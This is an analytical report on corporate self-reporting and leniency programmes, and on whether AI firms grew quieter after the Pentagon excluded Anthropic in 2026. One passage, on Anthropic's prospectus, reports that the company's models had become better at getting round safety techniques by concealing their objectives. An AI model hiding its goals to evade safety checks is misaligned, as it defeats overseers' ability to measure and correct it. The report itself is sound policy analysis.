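| Meta and young users in New Mexico | $567 million and changes to its platforms | $375 million |
| Meta and privacy in New Mexico | No separate amount | $25 billion |
| Anthem | $16 million | None |
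| Presence Health | None | $475,000 |

In five of the seven cases, the hazard cost the company more than concealment or delay did. But if we count only money that went to governments or to projects they approved, concealment or delay cost more in five. Regulators fined both GSK and Cruise for what they had left out of their reports, but did not fine GSK for Avandia's effect on the heart or Cruise for running over the pedestrian. It was patients, customers and injured people who made the companies pay for the danger.

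Meta's privacy case is by far the most expensive. In October 2026 a judge ordered the company to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). A jury had found that Meta wilfully lied on 26 occasions about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, as Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported. The judgment is more than 26 times what Meta owes in the case about young users, so it can skew any average that includes it.

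The two columns partly overlap. If DuPont had reported its water tests in 1987, fewer people would have drunk contaminated water for as long, and the company might have faced fewer lawsuits. Part of the $671 million is therefore also a cost of silence. GSK's lost sales are different, because fuller reporting to the FDA might have led to earlier warnings and reduced sales sooner.

None of these companies appears to have suffered retaliation for disclosing a risk. Officials penalised hazards, late reports and false or incomplete accounts, usually under rules that applied to every firm in the industry. But companies that successfully conceal a danger never appear in such a table, so it overstates the penalty a firm should expect for staying silent. For example, the EPA did not get DuPont's placental data for nearly 20 years, and then only because local residents had sued.

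## Statistical studies of self-reporting and leniency

Statistical studies show better than case histories how often companies stay silent. When a government reduces the penalties for confessing and reports rise sharply, the increase gives some idea of how much companies had been withholding. Researchers can also compare what later happened to companies that came forward with what happened to similar companies that did not.

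These comparisons all suffer from selection bias, because companies choose whether to report and what to report. Suppose companies commit 900 minor violations, each carrying a fine of 10, and 100 serious ones, each carrying a fine of 200. They report half of the minor violations and a tenth of the serious ones, and inspectors then find a fifth of the unreported violations of each kind. The average fine is about 14 for a reported violation and 42 for one that inspectors found. This looks like a discount for self-reporting, but the fine for each kind of violation is the same whether the company reports it or inspectors find it.

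Selection can also make self-reporters seem to pay more. A company may confess only when it thinks investigators are about to find out anyway, and investigators tend to get close to large violations first.

### Environmental audits

A good deal of this research is about the Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 audit policy, which waives the punitive part of the fine for violations that firms find through regular audits. Firms that find a violation in some other way can get 75% off the punitive part. Either way, they still have to pay back whatever they saved by breaking the rule. In 2000 the agency extended the deadline for reporting violations from 10 days to 21.

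The agency cited the number of reports as proof of success, announcing that by October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, looked at what the firms had disclosed. They compared 137 self-reported cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 17,000 administrative cases that the agency had brought in the ordinary way. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of those in the ordinary cases. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for a self-reported violation and $17,800 for one in the ordinary cases. Of the 600 violations that the telephone company GTE disclosed, 511 were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

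The way the agency calculates the discount may explain much of this. A firm that reports pays only the part of the fine that recovers its savings, while a firm that keeps quiet risks the whole fine. If the punitive part is a share *x* of the total and the chance of detection is *p*, reporting is cheaper when *p* is greater than 1 − *x*. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices, and the punitive part of its fine would have been $2.38 million, so reporting made sense if it thought the chance of detection was above about 2%. For a factory whose savings from not installing a filter made up half the fine, reporting would make sense only if it thought inspectors had at least an even chance of catching it.

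Pfaff and Sanchirico offered other explanations that their data could not rule out. Paperwork mistakes may be cheaper to find than leaks. A firm that admits to illegal emissions may invite private lawsuits, which the agency's discount does not prevent. Some firms may also have confessed to small violations to keep inspectors away from large ones. The study's main weakness is that ordinary cases show what inspectors look for, not everything firms do wrong. A firm could also have audited itself, repaired a serious leak and told nobody. That would be a success for the environment, but it would appear in neither set of cases.

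#### Whether inspectors reward confession

Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, tested whether disclosing a violation makes a facility less likely to be inspected. Her data covered about 631,000 American facilities that handle hazardous waste, 325 of which had disclosed a violation in 2001, and recorded which ones inspectors visited in 2002. A typical facility had a 1.87% chance of an inspection if it had disclosed nothing and a 0.04% chance if it had disclosed a violation. For a facility with recent violations, disclosure cut the chance from 15.33% to 0.08%. Averaged over all facilities, disclosure reduced the chance of an inspection by about four-fifths.

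Facilities that expect frequent inspections are also more likely to disclose violations, so simply comparing facilities that disclosed with those that did not would have been misleading. Stafford therefore used differences between state laws, some of which give firms immunity from civil penalties for violations they report themselves. Immunity makes disclosure more attractive but gives inspectors no obvious reason to visit or avoid a particular site, which let her separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of being a likely target for inspection. Her result depends on that assumption and on only 325 disclosures in a single year, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

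Her figures also give a rough idea of how much went unreported. Inspectors visited about 3% of the facilities in 2001 and found violations at roughly a third of those. They choose suspicious sites, so the rate elsewhere was probably lower. Even if it was a tenth as high, some 20,000 uninspected facilities had a violation they could have disclosed, assuming they knew about it.

Firms that want to avoid scrutiny have as much reason to seek an inspector's goodwill as honest firms do. Toffel and Short (2011) addressed this problem in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* by tracking firms after they reported themselves. They too found that regulators shifted their attention away from these firms. The firms' compliance and environmental performance also improved, so Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter treatment was justified.

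Some of the improvement in compliance may only reflect less frequent inspections, which find fewer violations. The better environmental performance is harder to explain this way. A new manager or a worried board may still have caused both the self-report and the improvement, in which case the policy only identified firms that were already reforming. Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Stafford found in 2011 that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance among hazardous waste producers in Michigan. This does not directly contradict Toffel and Short, because many firms audit themselves without reporting what they find.

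The audit policy therefore probably encourages firms to report their own violations, and it doesn't seem to protect many bad firms. But it has little bearing on severe dangers, because it excludes violations that caused serious harm and offers less to firms that saved more by polluting.

### The chemical industry's overdue studies

In 1991 the EPA offered an amnesty to chemical companies that were late in reporting substantial risks, which provides a better test of whether companies withhold evidence of danger. By 1990 some of them were complaining that the high penalties for late reports discouraged companies from searching their old files, according to the EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991).

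The agency denied that it had changed the rules, but offered fixed penalties to companies that signed up for a programme and searched their files. A company would pay $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other overdue study, up to a total of $1 million. Outside the programme, the fine for a single study could reach $25,000 a day, and the agency warned companies that stayed out that it intended to pursue violations actively.

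A total of 123 companies took part in the amnesty programme. According to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* (2014), they made about 10,500 submissions, or roughly 85 each. The agency received 19,250 submissions in total between January 1977 and November 2013, so companies sent in about 240 a year outside the amnesty. At that rate, 10,500 submissions would have taken about 44 years.

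The 10,500 submissions are the strongest evidence in any of these studies that companies had been silent about possible dangers on a large scale. Some reported hazards that companies had concealed, but others corrected honest mistakes or were sent as a precaution. The agency itself thought that some companies had misunderstood the law, for example by dismissing tumours in laboratory animals because other evidence pointed the other way. The amnesty also gave companies good reason to send in doubtful studies. For $6,000, or for nothing if it had reached the cap, a company could remove any risk of a much larger fine for a study that it might not have needed to report.

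The figures also cannot separate the effect of the penalty cap from the effect of the threat of enforcement. The agency had recently brought several cases against companies for failing to report, and it announced the cap and tougher enforcement together. Without the threat, the cap might have achieved much less.

The amnesty also failed to bring in at least one important finding, DuPont's evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. The agency could offer relief only from its own fines, but a company deciding whether to report such a finding also has to consider lawsuits and lost sales.

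Companies have since reported more often. A later version of EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* gives a total of 25,222 notices by mid-December 2025, or almost 500 a year since late 2013. The agency has had trouble keeping up. In October 2025 it announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 company notifications about chemical risks, about six years' worth at the recent rate, and had passed more than 900 of them to other parts of the agency (EPA, 2025).

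### Cartels and the race to confess

Competition authorities offer a much larger reward than the environmental agency, but only to one firm. In the United States, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it can avoid prosecution entirely if it cooperates and meets other conditions. Since April 2022 a company must also have reported promptly after discovering the offence, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*. A firm that has found signs of a cartel but hasn't finished investigating can ask for a "marker", which holds its place in the queue. The Justice Department (2022) allows only one marker at a time for each conspiracy.

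Leniency works by making cartel members afraid of one another. Suppose detection would cost each firm 100, and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering the cartel on their own. Confessing would cost a firm 20 in lost cartel profits. While the members trust each other, the expected cost of silence is 10 each, so nobody confesses. But if a firm thinks there is a 20% chance that a partner will confess first, its expected cost of silence rises to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28, and it should hurry to confess. Its partners can make the same calculation, which makes each firm more worried that another will confess first.

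In 1993 the Justice Department made immunity much easier to obtain. By 2001 applications had risen more than tenfold, according to Scott Hammond, then the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement. He said that over the previous five years the immunity programme had led to more detections and prosecutions than all the department's search warrants, secret recordings and cooperating informants combined.

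Researchers can count only the cartels that authorities discover, so a rise in confessions alone does not show that there are fewer cartels. More discoveries could mean better detection or more price-fixing. To address this, Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, predicted how discoveries should change over time. If leniency helps authorities detect cartels, discoveries should jump soon after the policy changes. If it also discourages firms from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level because there are fewer left to find. Miller tested this on every American cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years, and the data fitted both predictions.

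This method cleverly avoids the selection problem because it doesn't compare firms that confessed with firms that did not. Its main weakness is that it relies on one policy change in one country. Tougher sentences or a shift towards international cases in the same years could have produced some of the pattern. Steffen Brenner, who studied the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme, found no clear evidence that it made cartels less stable. This may be because the European programme was less generous and less predictable than the American one.

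Firms that trust their partners and expect no investigation have little to gain from immunity. If an authority cut back its own investigations because confessions were already uncovering violations, firms might therefore stop confessing.

### Foreign bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act prohibits the companies it covers from bribing foreign officials. Prosecutors have long promised to treat companies that report themselves more leniently, a promise that lawyers have long doubted.

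In *Punishing the Penitent* (2011), Bruce Hinchey compared fines with the size of the bribes in cases from 2002 to 2009. Companies that had disclosed bribes voluntarily paid more per dollar of bribes than companies that had not. Taken at face value, this means that voluntary disclosure led to higher fines.

Selection effects are a good reason not to take Hinchey's result at face value. The best outcome for a company that self-reports is that prosecutors bring no case, and at that time they often said nothing publicly when they dropped one. The comparison left out these companies, so it set the self-reporters who had done worst against everyone else prosecutors had caught. A thorough internal investigation may also uncover misconduct that raises the fine without adding much to the known bribes. The sample was also small enough that a few cases with tiny bribes and ordinary fines could change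 the averages a great deal. Hinchey's result is still useful because a cautious company lawyer would have seen the same pattern, and could not have been reassured by lenient decisions that the government kept private.

In 2016 the Justice Department made its promises more definite with a pilot programme that spelled out the discounts available. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said in November 2017 that the department's foreign bribery unit had received 30 voluntary disclosures in the programme's 18 months, up from 18 in the previous 18 months. That is an increase of two-thirds, but it amounts to 12 disclosures, and the department had hired more prosecutors and investigators for this work.

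The department's Criminal Division went further in May 2025. Under its revised policy, a company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and puts things right will not be prosecuted unless there are aggravating circumstances, such as especially serious misconduct. Previously, such a company had only a presumption that it would not be prosecuted. It must still give up its profits from the offence. A company that reports in good faith but narrowly misses the conditions can expect a fine 75% below the bottom of the normal range and an agreement that avoids a criminal conviction. Companies that cooperate but do not come forward can have their fines reduced by at most 50%.

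In August 2025 the U.S. Justice Department declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual, which had reported bribes paid by its Indian subsidiary to officials at state-owned banks. The company gave up about $4.7 million in profits. Because the department publishes such decisions, future researchers can include some of the successful self-reports that Hinchey could not see.

The same administration also gave companies less reason to self-report. President Trump paused new foreign bribery cases in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed them in June with narrower priorities. A company that thinks it is now unlikely to be caught gains less from even a generous discount, so few disclosures in the next few years would not show that the 2025 policy had failed.

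### Aviation's confidential reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Many did not trust the FAA because it could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over licences, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports.

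Reporting an incident also gives pilots limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and been the pilot's first in five years. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports as evidence, except for crimes and accidents.

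In its early years the system received about 400 reports a month. Before the pandemic it was receiving around 100,000 a year, and the total has passed two million. These figures show that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if they trust the recipient, but they don't measure how much safer flying became as a result. In 2004 Congress's audit office noted that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national programme for evaluating the system. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, navigation and training also contributed.

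The reports are also a poor guide to how often errors occur. Pilots have the strongest reason to file when they think an air traffic controller has noticed their mistake, so the database probably overrepresents altitude errors that showed up on radar relative to errors that nobody else saw.

#### Southwest Airlines

A separate FAA programme lets airlines avoid fines for violations they disclose themselves, provided they stop the violation immediately. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s, which had by then made almost 60,000 flights. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline accepted the disclosure but let the planes keep flying. The planes made another 1,451 flights before Southwest finished inspecting them, and several had cracks.

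Two FAA inspectors who had tried to stop this took the matter to Congress, which held hearings in April 2008. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA office had become too close to Southwest. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million in March 2008, and the airline settled for $7.5 million a year later.

Southwest's disclosure was accurate, but a friendly supervisor abused the programme by treating the report as a substitute for the repair. He could do so because the programme relied on his word that the violation had stopped. One case can't show how common this was, but it shows why counting disclosures is a bad way to judge a programme, since this one would have counted as a success.

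### Telling patients about mistakes

Hospitals traditionally said little after a medical error because they feared lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began investigating errors, telling patients what had happened, and offering an apology and compensation when the hospital was at fault. When they thought the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended themselves. They had fully introduced this approach by February 2003.

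In a 2010 article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Allen Kachalia and colleagues used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare legal claims before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 visits or stays (36%), and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 (65%). The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the average monthly cost of liability fell by more than half.

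Hospitals had expected disclosing mistakes to bring more claims, so the result is surprising even if disclosure caused none of the improvement. However, the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The university's hospitals were also unusual because they employed their own doctors and insured themselves, so they could admit a mistake without asking an outside insurer, and they kept the savings.

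In 2018, a better-designed study by Kachalia and a different group of colleagues compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted a similar programme with other hospitals in the state. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, while most other outcomes did not change significantly. These results support a more modest conclusion than the Michigan figures do. Honesty with patients doesn't seem to cost hospitals more, and may save some of them money.

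### Comparing the schemes

These schemes differ in what they offer and in what researchers have managed to measure.

| Scheme | What the reporter gets | Evidence on reporting | Evidence on the underlying problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental audits | No punitive fine, and fewer inspections | Mostly minor violations, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico | Better performance afterwards, according to Toffel and Short |
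| Chemical amnesty | A fixed price per study and a $1 million cap | About 10,500 submissions | None |
| Cartels | Immunity for the first firm | A more than tenfold rise in applications | Fewer cartels formed, according to Miller |
| Foreign bribery | No prosecution, or a reduced fine | 30 disclosures, up from 18 | None |
| Aviation | Confidentiality and limited immunity | More than two million reports | No formal evaluation by 2004 |
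| Michigan hospitals | No promise from anyone | Disclosure was hospital policy | Fewer claims and lawsuits, though not necessarily fewer errors |

Reporting rose most where people knew in advance what would happen if they reported themselves. Chemical companies could calculate their penalty to the dollar, and pilots knew which mistakes qualified for leniency. Prosecutors had far more discretion in bribery cases, at least until recently, and relatively few companies came forward. The comparison is rough, because thousands of pilots make small errors every month, while far fewer companies bribe foreign officials.

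The schemes also worked best for problems that someone else might reveal. Cartel members fear exposure by their partners, pilots fear detection by radar, and Stafford found that the facilities inspectors visited most were more likely to disclose. A company has much less reason to report a hazard that it alone has discovered and expects nobody else to find, even though these are the findings the public most needs it to share.

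### Leniency and government contracts

Leniency means giving up a penalty that the government is entitled to impose. A supplier that criticises the government or declines a contract term has usually broken no rule, so there is nothing to forgive. It needs an assurance that officials will not harm it in ways they have no right to, and a reduced penalty cannot provide that. Seeking leniency for a refusal could even do harm, because the supplier would be conceding that refusing was an offence. Companies that joined the 1991 chemical amnesty had to accept that every study they submitted counted as a violation, and the agency could treat these violations as prior offences if the companies broke the same rule again.

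The incentive to confess first also doesn't apply to a supplier objecting to a contract, because it depends on several firms hiding the same wrongdoing. A supplier gains no protection by being the first to object, and if anything would rather be the second.

The findings about discretion do apply to retaliation. Stafford found that inspectors rewarded firms for disclosure by inspecting them less, although the EPA had never formally promised to do so. Officials with that kind of discretion can also punish a firm quietly, by delaying a permit or choosing another bidder. She could detect the reward only because the government keeps records on hundreds of thousands of similar facilities. The Pentagon buys advanced AI models from a handful of suppliers, too few for a statistical study to detect a similar pattern of punishment in its contracts.

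Pilots began to trust aviation's reporting system after NASA took over the reports from their regulator. AI developers have no such separation when they report to the American government. A developer that shares a worrying test result with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is sharing it with the Commerce Department, which can take its product off the market. A separate recipient would help with confidential findings but not with public criticism, because a company that warns the public under its own name is not anonymous.

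The Michigan hospitals are the closest parallel to a supplier telling its customer bad news. Their openness seems to have reduced conflict, which is encouraging for a contractor that must report a fault in its own product. But a hospital that compensated a patient had settled with the person most likely to sue it, while a contractor that satisfies the Pentagon may still face action by the Commerce Department or the White House.

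## Whether AI firms have become quieter

How much the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic frightened other AI companies depends partly on how much it harmed Anthropic, and the company gave different audiences different impressions of that harm.

### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

On March 5, the day after the Pentagon's notices arrived, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected and covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Four days later, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the California court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit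 billions in sales harm reputation*.

Both statements can be true. Amodei described what the notices legally required, while Rao estimated how customers would behave, allowing that some might read the ban as broadly as possible. Each also had a reason for his emphasis, since Amodei wanted to keep his customers and Rao was supporting a request for an emergency injunction. A court grants one only if waiting would cause harm that it could not easily repair later.

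The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic lost some business before the March injunction. Defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and some investors had similar worries. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if the full measures stood.

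Worried inquiries do not necessarily lead to cancellations, however. In March, Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses would put "pencils down" on Anthropic projects and called the situation a nightmare for the company. If many did, the effect is hard to see in its revenue. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. The table's amounts for the first two quarters are calculated from these figures.

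| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Main restrictions in force |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | About $4.7 billion | All the February and March measures, for about a month |
| April to June | About $11.5 billion | The Section 4713 designation, and export controls for 18 days in June |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | The Section 4713 designation |

Investors were not put off either. In June, Roytburg had described the government's power to shut off Anthropic's products as a new problem for the company's planned share sale. But when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, it sold its shares for $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in the spring. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day.

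In early October, some prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion, but by November they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* links the lower estimates to a company briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares. Investors may also have lowered their estimates because of political risk, but nobody can tell by how much from the share price.

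#### Why the growth does not show that the ban was harmless

Almost all of this growth came after Judge Lin's March injunction suspended the broadest measures, including Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and left only the Section 4713 designation in force. So from late March, a bank or retailer had no legal reason to drop Claude, even if it also sold to the military.

Demand for Anthropic's products, especially its programming tool Claude Code, was also rising so fast that it could have hidden a large loss. Even if the exclusion had cost the company $3 billion in sales, its accounts would still show rapid growth, because quarterly revenue rose by more than $6 billion between the first quarter and the second.

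A more informative test would compare Claude's sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar companies that have no Pentagon business. Direct sales to the government are weak evidence because they bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The larger danger was that private companies would drop Claude to protect their own government contracts, and the injunction removed most of that danger within a month.

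Anthropic's case doesn't show that other developers could withstand a public fight with the government. Anthropic had a product that customers badly wanted and enough money to run two lawsuits at once, and it won early relief from one of the two courts it asked. A smaller company that sold mainly to defence contractors might not have survived the first month of uncertainty.

### What Anthropic told its investors

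Anthropic's prospectus, published on October 26, warned that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), this could include investigations, selective use of the rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic also said that officials might enforce rules against it that they did not enforce against competitors in a similar position.

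The warning needs some discounting, because companies that sell shares can be sued over risks they leave out, so their lawyers list everything they can think of. SpaceX's prospectus also warned that it could lose business if its relations with federal agencies worsened. Mint noted that Anthropic's warning went further by describing how officials' opinion of the company could spread to its commercial customers and partners. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company thought customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, regardless of how the Pentagon litigation ended.

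The same document is evidence against a chilling effect, at least at Anthropic. The company wrote that it had supported political groups and spoken publicly about AI policy, and that it expected to continue. It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting round certain safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Some of this disclosure was compulsory, because securities law requires a company to describe its main risks. But a company afraid to speak would probably have written less than the roughly 94 pages that Anthropic did.

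### Testimony from employees and trade associations

In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies wrote that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among those best placed to understand how AI could be catastrophically misused. Trade associations said in another brief that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or fair process. Lin relied on both briefs when she ruled that the measures would deter a person of ordinary firmness, a point the government did not dispute.

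These briefs are arguments for one side, and they were not tested by cross-examination. The passages Lin quoted predict silence but do not identify any finding that anyone had withheld. The employees are also awkward evidence of fear, since they had just criticised the government in a public court filing. But the people who were most afraid would not have joined such a brief, so it cannot show how many of them there were.

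The trade associations gave more detail in Washington. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which three other associations joined, explains why contractors could not simply delete Claude. Programmers had used it to write code at every level of their products, and companies often could no longer tell which lines had come from Claude. Some members expected replacing it to take at least six months. The Pentagon had given its contractors 180 days to certify that they had removed Claude, but the associations said contracting officers were pressing for answers within days or weeks.

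The associations also listed unanswered questions, such as whether a cloud company that offered Claude alongside dozens of other models would have to stop offering it to civilians. They warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk.

Most of this concerns a different fear from the one the employees described. A contractor that has just spent months removing a supplier's software has learned to avoid suppliers that quarrel with the government, but it may never have had a dangerous finding to publish. Its fear could still affect what AI developers say, because developers whose customers dislike controversy will lose sales if they cause it, even if officials take no action against them.

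The members also spoke through their associations instead of suing or filing under their own names. That may reflect caution, like that of the law firms that agreed to help the administration's opponents only in secret, but industries also ordinarily address courts through their associations.

### Fear of regulators in other industries

Banking offers a longer record of firms choosing not to complain about their regulators. American bank examiners visit regularly, see confidential files and give ratings that affect what a bank may do. Since 1994, Congress has required the banking agencies to let banks appeal examiners' findings and to protect those that do from retaliation. The law professor Julie Andersen Hill found in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) that banks seldom appealed. Bankers often say they fear an examiner will be harsher on the next visit.

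The small number of appeals does not prove that this fear is justified, or that it is the main reason banks rarely appeal. Some banks accept that the examiner was right, and others expect the agency to side with its own staff. Still, the banking example suggests that a formal promise of protection may not be enough when the same officials will keep wide discretion over the firm for years.

The Pentagon's own suppliers rarely complain either. A company that loses a competition for a contract can file a formal protest, but a 2018 study by the research organisation RAND found protests against fewer than 0.3% of Pentagon contracts. This figure is even weaker evidence about fear than the banking study, because most contracts leave no losing bidder with a good case. It mainly shows that silence is normal among these suppliers, and so is not in itself a sign of fear.

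### Which rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. By March 9, Pentagon officials had said that both OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI could supply classified systems, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026).

OpenAI published part of its contract, which let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The company also said it would not support mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the published wording on weapons restricted the Pentagon only where law or policy already required human control. OpenAI said it would also rely on technical safeguards that it controlled.

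In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in this arrangement "safety theater", as Judge Lin recounted, and said that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported President Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost a major customer, so his view of OpenAI's motives deserves little weight. His complaint about the contract has more substance, because a limit that repeats existing law no longer holds once the law changes.

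OpenAI's agreement is weak evidence that fear changed its behaviour. It had an obvious commercial reason to accept, and the Pentagon had required the clause in all its AI contracts since January. Three days before the exclusion, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If he was right, they had settled their positions before the government punished anyone. OpenAI also said publicly that the Pentagon should not designate Anthropic, its competitor, a supply-chain risk.

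Still, the government treated the two companies very differently, even though they had named similar dangers. OpenAI stated limits but accepted the clause, whereas Anthropic insisted on limits that would have overridden it. Another supplier could conclude that it may publish its worries about military AI as long as it accepts the clause.

### How much developers publish about risk

AI developers had become less open before any of these events. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so part of the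 fall may come from a harder test.

The exclusion cannot have caused the decline, because the 2025 index appeared in December 2025, more than two months earlier. Developers probably disclosed less because describing their training data helps rivals and may attract copyright suits. The same reasons could explain a low score in a later edition. The index also measures whole categories of information, so a company could keep its score while withholding its most important test result.

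A few reports describe research that companies are said to have held back:

- The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had become slower to publish and sometimes blocked papers. Former and current researchers said the company did not want to help competitors or make its own Gemini model look bad.
- Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two employees had left partly for this reason. OpenAI denied that it was suppressing findings.

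Neither report cites fear of the government as a reason, and both predate the exclusion. They show that developers already had several reasons to withhold bad news, and those reasons still applied in 2026. If a company shelved a paper this year, even its managers may not know how much concern about the Pentagon, rather than competitors, influenced them.

The political climate was also making executives careful, already nine months before the exclusion. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in May 2025 that most technology chief executives were trying to gain favour with the new administration, while Anthropic was lobbying against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The lobbying annoyed White House staff, as did Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

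### Warnings that continued

People at AI companies kept warning about AI in large numbers in 2026. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. They signed a month after the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic and a month before Lin's final ruling in the company's favour, so they could not have known how Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon would end.

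In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Axios reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. President Trump mocked Amodei on social media that month as a "perfect little angel", but the two men had dinner around the time Anthropic filed its prospectus. Private subscribers filed an antitrust suit over the executives' statements.

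Responding to Hegseth's order in February, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It has kept to that position so far, even though doing so led to the exclusion.

This is evidence against the idea that the government has frightened the industry into general silence, but it is less reassuring about the disclosures that matter most. Signing a letter with 1,100 signatures, or taking a position that four rival companies share, is fairly safe because officials cannot easily punish everyone involved. The letter and the September statements also concerned AI as a whole. An engineer who finds that one company's model can help to build a weapon has less of this protection, and publishing the finding gives officials a specific product to restrict.

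The September statements also came before the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion on September 25, when executives knew only of Lin's favourable ruling. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptography findings after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, but they had cleared the details with the government first.

### Refusing compared with warning

AI companies seem to have more reason to fear refusing the government than warning the public. The Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's warnings for two years and moved against the company when it rejected the contract clause. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark suffered only a public insult for one such warning. David Sacks made the "fear-mongering" accusation in October 2025 in response to an essay in which Clark had written that developers were growing "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with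 Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

The D.C. Circuit's distinction between advocacy and contract terms strengthens this difference. A company lawyer who took the ruling at face value would tell a client that it could keep issuing warnings but should be very careful about turning down the Pentagon.

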